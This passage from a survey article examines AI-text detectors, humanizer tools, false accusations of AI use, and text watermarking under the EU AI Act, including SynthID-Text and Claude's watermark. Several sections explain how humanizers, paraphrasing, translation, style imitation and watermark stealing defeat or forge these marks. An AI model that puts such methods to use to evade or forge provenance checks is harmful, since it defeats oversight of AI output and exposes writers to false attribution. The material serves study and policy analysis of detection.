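Jabarian and Imas propose a limit on false accusations, which they call a policy cap. The table shows the share of AI text each detector missed at three caps, with ranges across the four models.

| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap | Missed at a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
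| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa classifier | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

Pangram was the only detector that met the 0.5% cap on false positives and still caught nearly all the AI text from every model. GPTZero's 100% miss rate under the cap comes from how it scores text, not from a total failure to detect AI text. It apparently gave about 14 human passages the same top score as AI text, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those passages flagged nothing at all. The cap allowed about 10 false flags, and the difference between 10 and 14 could easily be chance.

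These results slightly overstate the performance of all the detectors, because the researchers set the thresholds on the same passages they used for the test. A university would have to set its own thresholds on essays it knew its students had written themselves. Even if the detector flagged none of them, the university would need about 600 essays to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate was below 0.5%.

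### Two opposite results on humanizers

Jabarian and Imas also put every AI passage through a commercial humanizer. Pangram still missed no more than 5% of the passages in any combination of model and genre. Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found almost the opposite for Pangram. They took 642 published abstracts from four academic fields and used a language model to produce three versions of each, two by revising the abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. After a different humanizer rewrote these versions, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. Before humanizing, Pangram had missed 14% to 19% and GPTZero 38% to 44%, mostly among the revised abstracts.

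The two studies used different humanizers, kinds of text and detector versions, so both results may well be right. A public leaderboard for October 2026 suggests how much the choice of humanizer matters. Seven commercial detectors scored every rewrite from 11 humanizers, one of which seems to be the tool that Karr and colleagues used. The detectors gave that tool's output an average human probability of only 13%, compared with 96% for the most evasive tool. Claims that a detector "resists humanizers" or that a humanizer beats detectors therefore mean little without the name and date of the opposing tool.

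### What humanizers do to the facts

Karr and colleagues did not check whether their humanized abstracts kept the original meaning. In two of Jabarian and Imas's published examples, the humanizer changed the content. It credited advice about respectful language to a "Council of Mayo Clinic" that the original did not mention, and attributed the defeat of a bill in the North Dakota Senate to a recent court loss.

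Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, measured such changes in the leaderboard's texts. Their program listed the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in each AI-written original and checked whether they survived in the rewrite. Of the 33 originals, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each of the 11 commercial humanizers altered or dropped a detail in 35% to 65% of these 20.

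Much of this comes from rewording quoted phrases. Only 6 of the 15 quoted phrases were statements by named people. The others were things like sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which a humanizer can reword without making anything false. If only changes to numbers and names are counted, the tools altered 11% to 58% of the documents that had any, and ten of the eleven tools altered at least 20%.

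In one check, about 16% of the alterations the program flagged weren't real. It also missed some real ones, such as when advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" became advice to take it easy the day before. Only AI systems checked the program, so a human audit would be stronger evidence.

Wang and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a tool evaded detectors and how well it retained details. The correlation was −0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.08, but eleven tools are too few to rule out a moderate link. The two tools that evaded detectors least still altered details in 45% and 55% of documents.

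Defenders can check for altered facts regardless of an article's style. An editor who suspects that an article has been humanized can look up its quotations and figures, and an invented quotation is a good reason to reject the article whoever wrote it.

### A general-purpose model as a detector

Wang and colleagues also compared detectors on 92 passages of US federal agency prose. For each passage, they had the human original, an AI rewrite in a stereotypically AI style, and four versions of that rewrite from an open humanizer. They tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR, a RoBERTa classifier and Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to possible answers to a question. Jev had no training for this task, and the researchers just asked it whether a human or an AI had produced the text.

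Jev separated the humanized versions from the human originals with an AUROC of 0.864, while the other four detectors scored between 0.65 and 0.69. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 80% of the humanized versions as AI, but also 24% of the human originals. At a university with 1,000 AI essays and 9,000 human ones, those rates would produce 800 correct flags and 2,160 false ones. At a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, Jev caught 57% of the humanized versions, but 44% of its flags at this university would still be wrong.

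Some of the 24% may not be errors, because part of the agency text dates from 2026 and its writers may have used AI. Jev's advantage over older detectors may also be narrow. In a small pilot on output from commercial humanizers, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did about as well as Jev. The matched comparison on agency text included no commercial detectors.

### Imitating an author

A writer can also avoid a model's usual style from the start. The research group Epoch AI tested this on the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all from before 2022 and divided equally among blogs, fiction and science. It gave three language models samples of an author's work and had each write a new passage in the same style. Each model then wrote a second passage on the same topic from a short, plain prompt.

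| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors caught almost all the plainly prompted text, so nearly all the misses were passages that imitated an author. Some of the misses were "Mixed" verdicts, which both Pangram and GPTZero can return. Epoch AI counted these as misses because a model had written the whole passage. Counting them as catches would lower the miss rates to 6% and 9%.

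Epoch AI doesn't explain why scientific prose was so much harder to detect. Formulaic writing can't be the whole reason, because the detectors caught nearly all the plainly prompted scientific passages. Writing samples may help a model sound human more in science than in other genres, but that is a guess.

A model imitating a writer's style generates the text directly, whereas a paraphrase attack rewords existing AI text. Imitation therefore avoids some weaknesses of humanizers, which can damage the original's facts and leave traces of their own, as DIPPER did. People may also ask a model to write in their own voice simply because they prefer it, with no intent to evade detection.

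However, a provider that stored its model's outputs, as Krishna and colleagues proposed, could easily recognise an imitation, because the submitted text would match the stored copy word for word, whereas a paraphrase would only resemble it. Imitation therefore mainly threatens detectors that rely only on style. It also brings AI text closer to human text, and Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling on detection is lowest when the two are most alike.

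### Looking for ideas beneath the wording

In August 2026 Pangram classified a Wall Street Journal op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller readily agreed that he had used AI, and the paper's opinion editor defended the piece, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. A detector that analyses wording can't test that defence, but Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, built a detector intended to test whether the ideas in a text are the writer's own.

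IdeaLens scores an outline of the document instead of its wording. A language model first reduces the text to an ordered list of points, each with a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of the content. The researchers trained IdeaLens on outlines of a million web documents, after a model reworded the outlines to remove phrases from the originals. They had no record of who had thought of the ideas, so they used Pangram's verdicts on the documents as labels, assuming that whoever wrote the words of an ordinary web page also supplied its ideas.

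IdeaLens was trained on simplified text, which is a kind of normalisation, and it still caught 91% of ordinary AI documents with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The detectors that lost accuracy when Shill and Nandi paraphrased every text before scoring it had not been trained on paraphrased text.

The table compares how often IdeaLens and Pangram 4 flagged several kinds of text.

| Text | IdeaLens | Pangram 4 |
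|---|---|---|
| Human text that AI polished or reworded | 5% | 56% |
| AI text written from a full human outline | 7% | 92% |
| Human stories written from AI outlines | 68% | 8% |
| AI essays paraphrased with DIPPER | 78% | 95% |

In the first three rows, the ideas and the words have different sources, and IdeaLens's labels mostly matched the source of the ideas. The evidence is weakest for the human stories, since there were only 50, written by 17 computer scientists. Rajendhran and colleagues think Pangram flagged a few of these stories because the writers kept character names that models favour, such as Mara.

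IdeaLens, which judges a text's outline rather than its wording, still lost an average of 6.4 points in detection rate across a range of humanizers and other attacks. A version of the same detector trained on full text lost 10.6 points, so using outlines helped, but Pangram 4 lost only 4.9. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that the paraphraser DIPPER changes content as well as style, which would explain why it lowered IdeaLens's detection rate more than Pangram 4's. If so, a humanizer that distorts an argument could also change whether IdeaLens attributes the ideas to a person or an AI.

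IdeaLens also can't identify which person a text's ideas came from. If a student has a model rewrite a classmate's essay, IdeaLens should usually pass it because the ideas are still human. Its scores also depend partly on the quality of the ideas. Ideas score as more AI-like when their details could apply to anything or their claims go beyond the evidence, and people have many ideas like that. IdeaLens flagged few human documents in the tests, but Rajendhran and colleagues warn against treating any single result as conclusive. IdeaLens flagged the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as AI-generated, but that doesn't establish where he got them.

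### Who uses detectors, and why

Publishing houses now use Pangram to vet manuscripts, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). Johnston describes editors who screen submissions because they receive so many. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily stopped accepting them. Researchers also rely on detectors to count AI text and, as with IdeaLens, to label training data.

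The main argument for using detectors is their low measured error rates. Besides the tests above, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes one in which Pangram and GPTZero each classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts without a mistake. Karr and colleagues found no false flags on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Johnston reports a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on academic papers, in which Pangram recognised AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from AI text.

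The other argument for detectors is deterrence. Publishers have added clauses on AI use to book contracts, but many writers think clauses that depend on honesty are ineffective. A detector that catches nearly all plainly prompted text helps enforce such clauses against people who do nothing to hide their AI use. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) objects that easy paraphrasing undermines the deterrent. The size of the effect is unclear because researchers have mostly measured error rates, not whether detectors change what people submit.

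Low error rates are most useful for estimating how much of a body of text is AI-written. Someone who knows a detector's error rates on that kind of text can correct the estimate without knowing which flags are wrong. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows a limit of this method. It reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero's and Pangram's "AI" verdicts, and higher ones when "Mixed" also counts as AI use, but it could not estimate the miss rate because nobody knew which applicants had used AI.

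### False accusations

When a detector wrongly flags human writing, the harm falls on the writer, who usually can't prove they didn't use AI. Johnston describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it herself and didn't get the job because of the result. The client says they decided based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing seem more human.

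The writer Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week, runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so that they would pass. Honest writers who do this use query access to the detector much as an evader would.

Testing short extracts also raises the risk of a false accusation. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes an accusation over a section of about 300 words. Pangram rated that section 100% AI and the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including the section, 100% human, both with high confidence. DeBoer says he used no AI. An essay of that length contains about 17 such sections. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, an accuser who tested them all would have about a 16% chance of finding at least one.

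Non-native English writers are the best-known group at risk of being wrongly flagged. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of their essays, but almost none by native writers. The usual explanation is that writers with smaller vocabularies choose more predictable words, which many older detectors used as a sign of AI.

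That figure is a poor guide to any particular detector today, because false positive rates for non-native writers can differ greatly between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one simple measure of word predictability. Professional human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The study included no native writers for comparison and no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

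Other groups may face similar problems. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork, with twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones reporting this. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts. Teachers can make false accusations without a detector, so abandoning detectors wouldn't necessarily end the problem.

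AI editing probably causes more disputes than errors on purely human text do. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the human abstracts that a model had revised, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. After all the AI versions were humanized, the two detectors flagged no more than 4% of them. A student who openly has a model polish a draft could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has a model write everything and then humanizes the text. The revisions went beyond correcting grammar, though, so some institutions would want a detector to flag them.

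Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. They present this as uneven treatment of different fields, but greater AI use among theologians may explain much of the gap, since neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, including those in theology.

### Accuracy claims and changing products

Pangram's maker claims one false flag in 24,000 cases, according to The Week. To support such a rate at 95% confidence, a tester would need about 72,000 human texts without a single false flag. The largest relevant test here is Rajendhran and colleagues', in which Pangram 4 flagged none of 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT. That puts the rate below about 1 in 3,300 for such documents, which is very good but much weaker than the company's claim. (Pangram gave the researchers free credits.)

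Workado advertised a detector as more than 98% accurate across all types of AI text, according to the Federal Register (2025). The National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, which is close to chance. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in its complaint that the detector's model could effectively classify only academic text.

The FTC gave final approval to an order against Workado in August 2025. The company must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its detectors' effectiveness when it makes the claim, keep that evidence, and notify customers of the settlement. CyberScoop notes that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing. The order applies only to Workado and sets no minimum accuracy, so an inaccurate detector can stay on the market if its maker describes it honestly.

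Unreliable AI detectors were still easy to find in 2026. For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, tested five tools on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Three tools never scored an article above 9% AI, a fourth gave scores from 5% to 76%, and the fifth rated every article at least 71% AI. Ten articles from one organisation can't establish that the first three tools are accurate, but they are enough to rule out using the fifth to judge authorship.

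Companies can update their detectors without notice, so even a sound test can go out of date without anyone realizing. The University of Kentucky warns in its guidance that a detector's effectiveness often changes within a semester. The studies above cover at least four versions of Pangram, from May 2025 to Pangram 4. A student who appeals a flag may be unable to reproduce it, and a university that set its threshold in September may have a different false positive rate by December. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, like stress tests for banks, so that institutions can reset their thresholds.

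The Authors Guild wants publishers to disclose their methods and let writers respond, and says they should never cancel a contract on a detector's result alone. Neil Clarke, Clarkesworld's editor, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He advises editors to reject suspicious work without accusing anyone. This protects writers' reputations, but a wrongly flagged writer who gets an ordinary rejection has no reason to contest it.

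## Text watermarks under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers of text-generating AI systems to mark their output so that machines can detect it. A developer that watermarks its model's text knows what pattern to look for and can calculate how often human writing would match it by chance. Commercial detectors, by contrast, infer authorship from style, so their error rates depend on whose writing they examine.

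### A simple watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published the best-known simple scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). If the model's tokens are treated as whole words, the scheme works like this:

1. A program combines a secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a marked half and an unmarked half. The same key and preceding word always give the same split, but it looks random to anyone without the key.
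2. The program slightly raises the probability of every marked word. If "overcast" and "grey" were equally likely and only "overcast" is marked, its probability might rise from 50% to 65%.
3. The model picks a word as usual, and that word helps to determine the next split.
4. Later, a detector with the key recreates each split and counts the marked words. It doesn't need the model or the user's request.

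The same push does little when one word is almost certain to come next. It would raise a marked word with a probability of 2% only to about 3.7%. This is why watermarks work poorly in code. They are also weaker in factual statements than in loose description.

Someone writing without the key uses marked words about half the time. A text of *n* words should then have about *n*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √(*n*/4). If the detector counts *k* marked words, its score is

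z = (*k* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4).

Suppose a 200-word passage has 130 marked words. The expected number by chance is 100, so z = 30/√50, or 4.2. Human writing would score that high about once in 90,000 passages.

If someone rewords the passage and half of the excess disappears, 115 marked words remain and z falls to 2.1. About 1 in 60 human-written passages would score at least that high. The mark is still present, but 200 words are too few to detect it reliably. An 800-word text with the same share of marked words would have 460, compared with 400 expected by chance, which brings z back to 60/√200, or 4.2.

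For a given rate of marked words, z grows with the square root of the text's length. If a fraction *f* of the excess remains, the text must have 1/*f*² times as many words to reach the original score.

| Share of the excess that survives | z at 200 words | Words needed for z = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 | 200 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 800 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 3,200 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 20,000 |

Mixing marked text with human writing has the same effect as rewording it. A student who puts 200 marked words into an 800-word essay and writes the other 600 also ends up with an excess of 30 in 800, which gives a z-score of 2.1.

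The operator could lower the threshold to catch more diluted text, but this would raise the number of false flags quickly. At the university with 9,000 human essays, a threshold of 4.2 would produce about one false flag per ten batches of that size, while a threshold of 2.1 would produce about 150 per batch.

These figures are based on the assumption that each word is an independent coin toss. Repetition breaks that assumption, because a phrase that appears five times gets the same marks five times. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) found that simple detectors flagged more human text than the theory predicted. Counting each repeated phrase only once largely fixed this.

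### How SynthID-Text differs

Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a more refined method, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, Google has used it on text from its Gemini models since 2024.

SynthID-Text replaces the push towards marked words with a knockout tournament. In a small version with two rounds, the model draws four candidates from its own probabilities, such as "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". A likely word can appear more than once. The key and the preceding words determine two values for each word, a 0 or 1 for each round. The method pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first-round value from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then compares the two winners' second-round values in the same way, and the model writes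 the overall winner.

The published version has 30 rounds. Running every round would require more than a billion candidates for each word, so the software calculates the tournament's effect on the probabilities directly.

The detector averages the values of the words in a text over all the rounds. Unmarked text should average 0.5 and marked text more. In the first round, let *c* be the chance that two draws from the model give the same word. Two identical candidates have an average value of 0.5. With two different ones, the winner has a value of 1 unless both have 0, so its average is 0.75. The expected value is therefore

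0.5*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*) = 0.75 − 0.25*c*.

If two words are equally likely, *c* is 0.5 and the expected value is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 98% and the other 2%, the expected value is 0.51. SynthID-Text therefore also needs more than one plausible word to choose from.

It improves on the simple scheme because it need not change how often the model uses each word. Both candidates in a match are drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the key is equally likely to favour either one. Averaged over all possible keys, each word therefore wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it without the watermark. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows where in pi the players started can check whether the moves came from those digits.

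Google tested whether its SynthID-Text watermark affected quality, using nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Thumbs-up rates for marked and unmarked responses differed by about 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by about 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Human raters who compared answers side by side also found no difference. Thumbs ratings are a coarse measure, but a test this large would probably have revealed any obvious decline. In separate tests on text that nobody had tried to disguise, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than comparable methods, including one that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022.

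Google also released the method for other developers, as Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced. The code alone isn't enough to detect Gemini's text, because detection also depends on the key.

### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". Article 50(2) exempts systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially alter the user's input. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide as EU transparency rules* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

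The marking duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. In an amending law, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Providers don't have to mark older output, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

The Act doesn't specify a technique, but providers can follow a voluntary code whose final version appeared on 10 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Providers that sign the code can use its measures to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't sign must each convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate, the Commission explains.

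About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's later list has 95 signatories for the section on providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It has 192 entries for the section on deployers, who use AI systems to publish content. Some organisations appear under both sections.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single marking technique is currently good enough for images, audio, video or text inside a file such as a PDF. Signatories must mark these with at least two layers, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

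Signatories don't have to mark texts shorter than 200 tokens, because current methods are too unreliable at that length. They may also store outputs and search them for matches, as Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023, but only as a supplement.

The Code's robustness requirements cover many of the attacks described in earlier sections. Marks should withstand word substitution, look-alike letters, inserted characters, paraphrasing and "translation cycles", as far as is technically feasible. Signatories must also assess deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate, and each provider tests its marks against its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two signatories could therefore both comply even if their marks differed greatly in strength, and outsiders would have trouble comparing the marks.

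### Signed metadata

Signed metadata usually follows C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a program makes an image, it writes a short record of where the image came from, hashes the file's contents and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

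C2PA metadata, when present, is stronger evidence than a watermark because a forger would need the private key, but it is much easier to lose. OpenAI notes that people can strip the metadata, and that uploads, screenshots, resizing or a change of file format can also remove or break it. Copying a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email leaves the metadata behind but keeps a watermark, because the watermark is in the wording.

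### Claude's watermark

*How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 14 August 2026) is the fullest public account of a commercial text watermark. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text in which a key and the few preceding words determine choices that would otherwise be random. The watermark does not identify the user, organisation or conversation. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit the watermark to the EU.

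Anthropic expected to add marks to older models over the following months. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, several of which predate August. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older ones if a developer changes certain settings.

Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark has limits. Short passages provide too little evidence to detect it, and facts and code leave the model few free choices. Light editing probably won't remove the mark, but a complete rewrite will. A detected mark means that Claude was probably involved, but text without one may still have come from an AI model, including another company's.

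People soon worried about what the mark would mean for text that Claude had only edited. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could give them an AI signature. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that the mark reaches proofreading, which the Act exempts, while a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a label. (The Act requires no visible label on text if someone has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.)

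Anthropic replies that the mark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a proofread draft contains little of it. For a rough estimate using the simple scheme, suppose a person writes 1,000 words and a model changes some of them, choosing marked words 65% of the time.

| What the model does | Words it chooses | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors | 30 | 0.3 |
| Rewrites half the draft | 500 | 4.7 |
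| Translates the draft | 1,000 | 9.5 |

Axios is therefore right to worry about translation, and Anthropic says that translations carry the mark. Stan's objection seems weaker for proofreading that only corrects errors, since a detector would rarely find the mark in 30 corrections. But a request to "clean this up" often produces much more than corrections. A press officer who asked for a polish could end up with a clearly marked document, even though all the facts and arguments were their own.

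OpenAI took longer to mark text and covers a smaller area. The editing company Vappingo reports that OpenAI announced its method, textGrain, on 5 October and began introducing it for some ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that developers using OpenAI's API can opt in, and that OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the mark.

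### How much rewriting weakens a mark

In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, strong paraphrasing with DIPPER hid the watermark from the detector more than 40% of the time. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues studied the simple scheme's durability more closely in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After heavy human paraphrasing, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

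Both results can be true because paraphrasing weakens this kind of watermark without necessarily erasing it. People and programs that reword a text usually keep some of its phrases, and those phrases still carry the watermark. An 800-token text is around 600 English words, which is a reasonable length for an essay but longer than most emails and social media posts.

Watermarks are also easier to remove by rewording when the scheme uses more preceding words to determine each mark, because a mark counts only if the word and all the words that determined it survive together. If rewording leaves each word in place with an independent probability of 80%, a pair survives 64% of the time but a run of five only 33%. Using more preceding words does make the key harder for an outsider to work out, so designers have to balance the two.

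Translation does more damage to a watermark because it replaces all the original words. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* that translation reduced the AUROC of the watermarks they tested to around the level of guessing. They then designed a scheme that recovered part of the loss by treating words with the same meaning in different languages alike.

SynthID-Text has the same weakness. Data Phoenix reported that it can't withstand heavy paraphrasing or translation, and Google warns in its documentation that either can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Neither source gives a figure. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) confirmed the problem in experiments and proposed adding a second watermark tied to the text's meaning, which raised F1 by an average of 11.1% across several kinds of alteration.

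In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that internal documents rated an earlier OpenAI watermark 99.9% effective on sufficiently long texts. The figure is often repeated, but OpenAI published no experiment that would let outsiders check it, and said at the time that the watermark was less robust against translation and rewording by another model. The figure is best read as a detection rate for unaltered text.

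The law may indirectly reduce the damage. If two companies both watermark their text, using one company's model to reword the other's text replaces the original watermark with a new one. The result is still detectable as AI text, though by a different company's detector.

### The argument that no strong watermark can exist

Better watermarks may have a limit. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

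- The attacker can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the original request.
- Small random changes often preserve quality, and enough of them can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

Most requests have a vast number of good answers. A detector must rarely flag text written without the key, so it can flag only a small share of these answers by chance. If enough small changes make a text's origin irrelevant, the result is effectively a random good answer, and a random good answer probably has no mark. More exactly,

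Pr[flagged] ≤ FPR + *d*,

where *d* measures how much the final text still depends on the original. With an FPR of 1% and a *d* of 2%, the detector flags the result at most 3% of the time. The proof works for any watermark, however clever, and the attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme.

Critics mostly accept the proof and dispute the assumptions. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on real text. Even after hundreds of changes, every text still had detectable traces of its origin, so *d* stayed well above zero. If *d* is 60%, the bound lets the detector flag up to 61% of the results, which hardly limits it. The best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% counting only those where people confirmed that the quality had survived.

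These results weaken the claim that removal is easy today, but they may not hold for long. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become more realistic as models improve, because better models are also better at judging quality. The 77% figure is from 2025 and is probably already out of date.

Zhang and colleagues also accept that weaker watermarks can be useful. Many people who submit AI text never try to hide it, or make only a few changes. Their result, like Cohen's proof about virus detectors, rules out a perfect method but doesn't determine how well an imperfect one works on the cases that occur in practice.

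### Forged marks

An attacker may also want to forge a watermark, for instance to discredit a rival's writing or to blame a company for something harmful. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an outsider could learn enough about several schemes from their output to do this. The attack cost less than $50 and worked more than 80% of the time on average.

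Watermarks can cause misattribution even when nobody forges them. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* notes that a quotation from Claude can carry its mark into another document. Someone could also have Claude translate a person's work and then present the marked translation as proof that the person used AI. Sadasivan and colleagues described a similar attack on detection based on stored outputs.

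Robustness makes another kind of misattribution easier. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* that a watermark robust to editing also survives malicious edits. Adding the word "not" to 200 words of sound medical advice could make it dangerous, yet z would stay at about 4.2 and the detector would still attribute the text to the model.

Two of the Code's aims therefore conflict for plain text. Bontcheva and colleagues want marks to withstand changes, but they also want signatories to measure whether their systems can detect tampering with marks meant to misrepresent where content came from. Signed metadata can reveal tampering because any change breaks the signature. A watermark that tolerates paraphrasing can't, so providers would need other evidence, such as stored outputs, to show that someone altered the text.

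### Who can use the detectors

Pang and colleagues found that a public detector helps people remove or forge watermarks, since they can test their attempts on it. This is one reason for providers to limit access to their detectors. The Code allows providers to restrict detectors for plain text to verified users with a legitimate need, such as journalists, researchers and schools, until more reliable methods exist. Its stated reason is that the results may mislead other people.

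Providers have taken up this option. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, and Google's public checker for Gemini accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to Vappingo. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026).

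An employer or a reader who receives a suspicious text therefore usually can't check it. A student whose university has access can't check an accusation either, which was one of Washington State's complaints about Turnitin.

Each detector recognises only its own provider's mark, so even eligible users may need to run several. A school that ran ten detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would wrongly flag almost 10% of human essays. With thresholds at a z of 4.2, the figure would be about 0.01%. Schools that check several providers therefore need very strict thresholds, which require longer texts. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, perhaps through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use.

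### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably the largest gap. In most schemes, separate software adds the watermark as the model picks its words. A company that offers the model as a service controls that software, but someone who runs a copy on their own computer can leave it out.

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, suggested building marks into the weights of such models during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act*. The final Code only encourages developers to implement watermarks at the model level. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a model can learn to produce marked text without extra software. However, the model lost this ability when they trained it further on ordinary text, and people who adapt open models routinely do such training.

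Signing the Code doesn't solve this for Meta and Mistral, which have both released open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers of such models, aren't on the Commission's list. The Act applies to any company that offers a system built on their models in the EU, whether or not it has signed.

The absence of a detected mark is weaker evidence that a person wrote a text when more people use unmarked models. Suppose the university with 1,000 AI essays and 9,000 human ones uses a combined detector that catches 90% of essays from marked models and makes almost no false flags. If 20% of the AI essays come from unmarked models, the detector catches 720 and misses 280, so about 3% of the essays without a detected mark are AI-written, compared with 10% of all essays. If half come from unmarked models, it misses 550, and about 6% of the essays without a detected mark are AI-written.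 Students who want to avoid detection have a reason to choose an unmarked model, so the unmarked share could rise once universities start to rely on the marks.

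## Output filters on deployed language models

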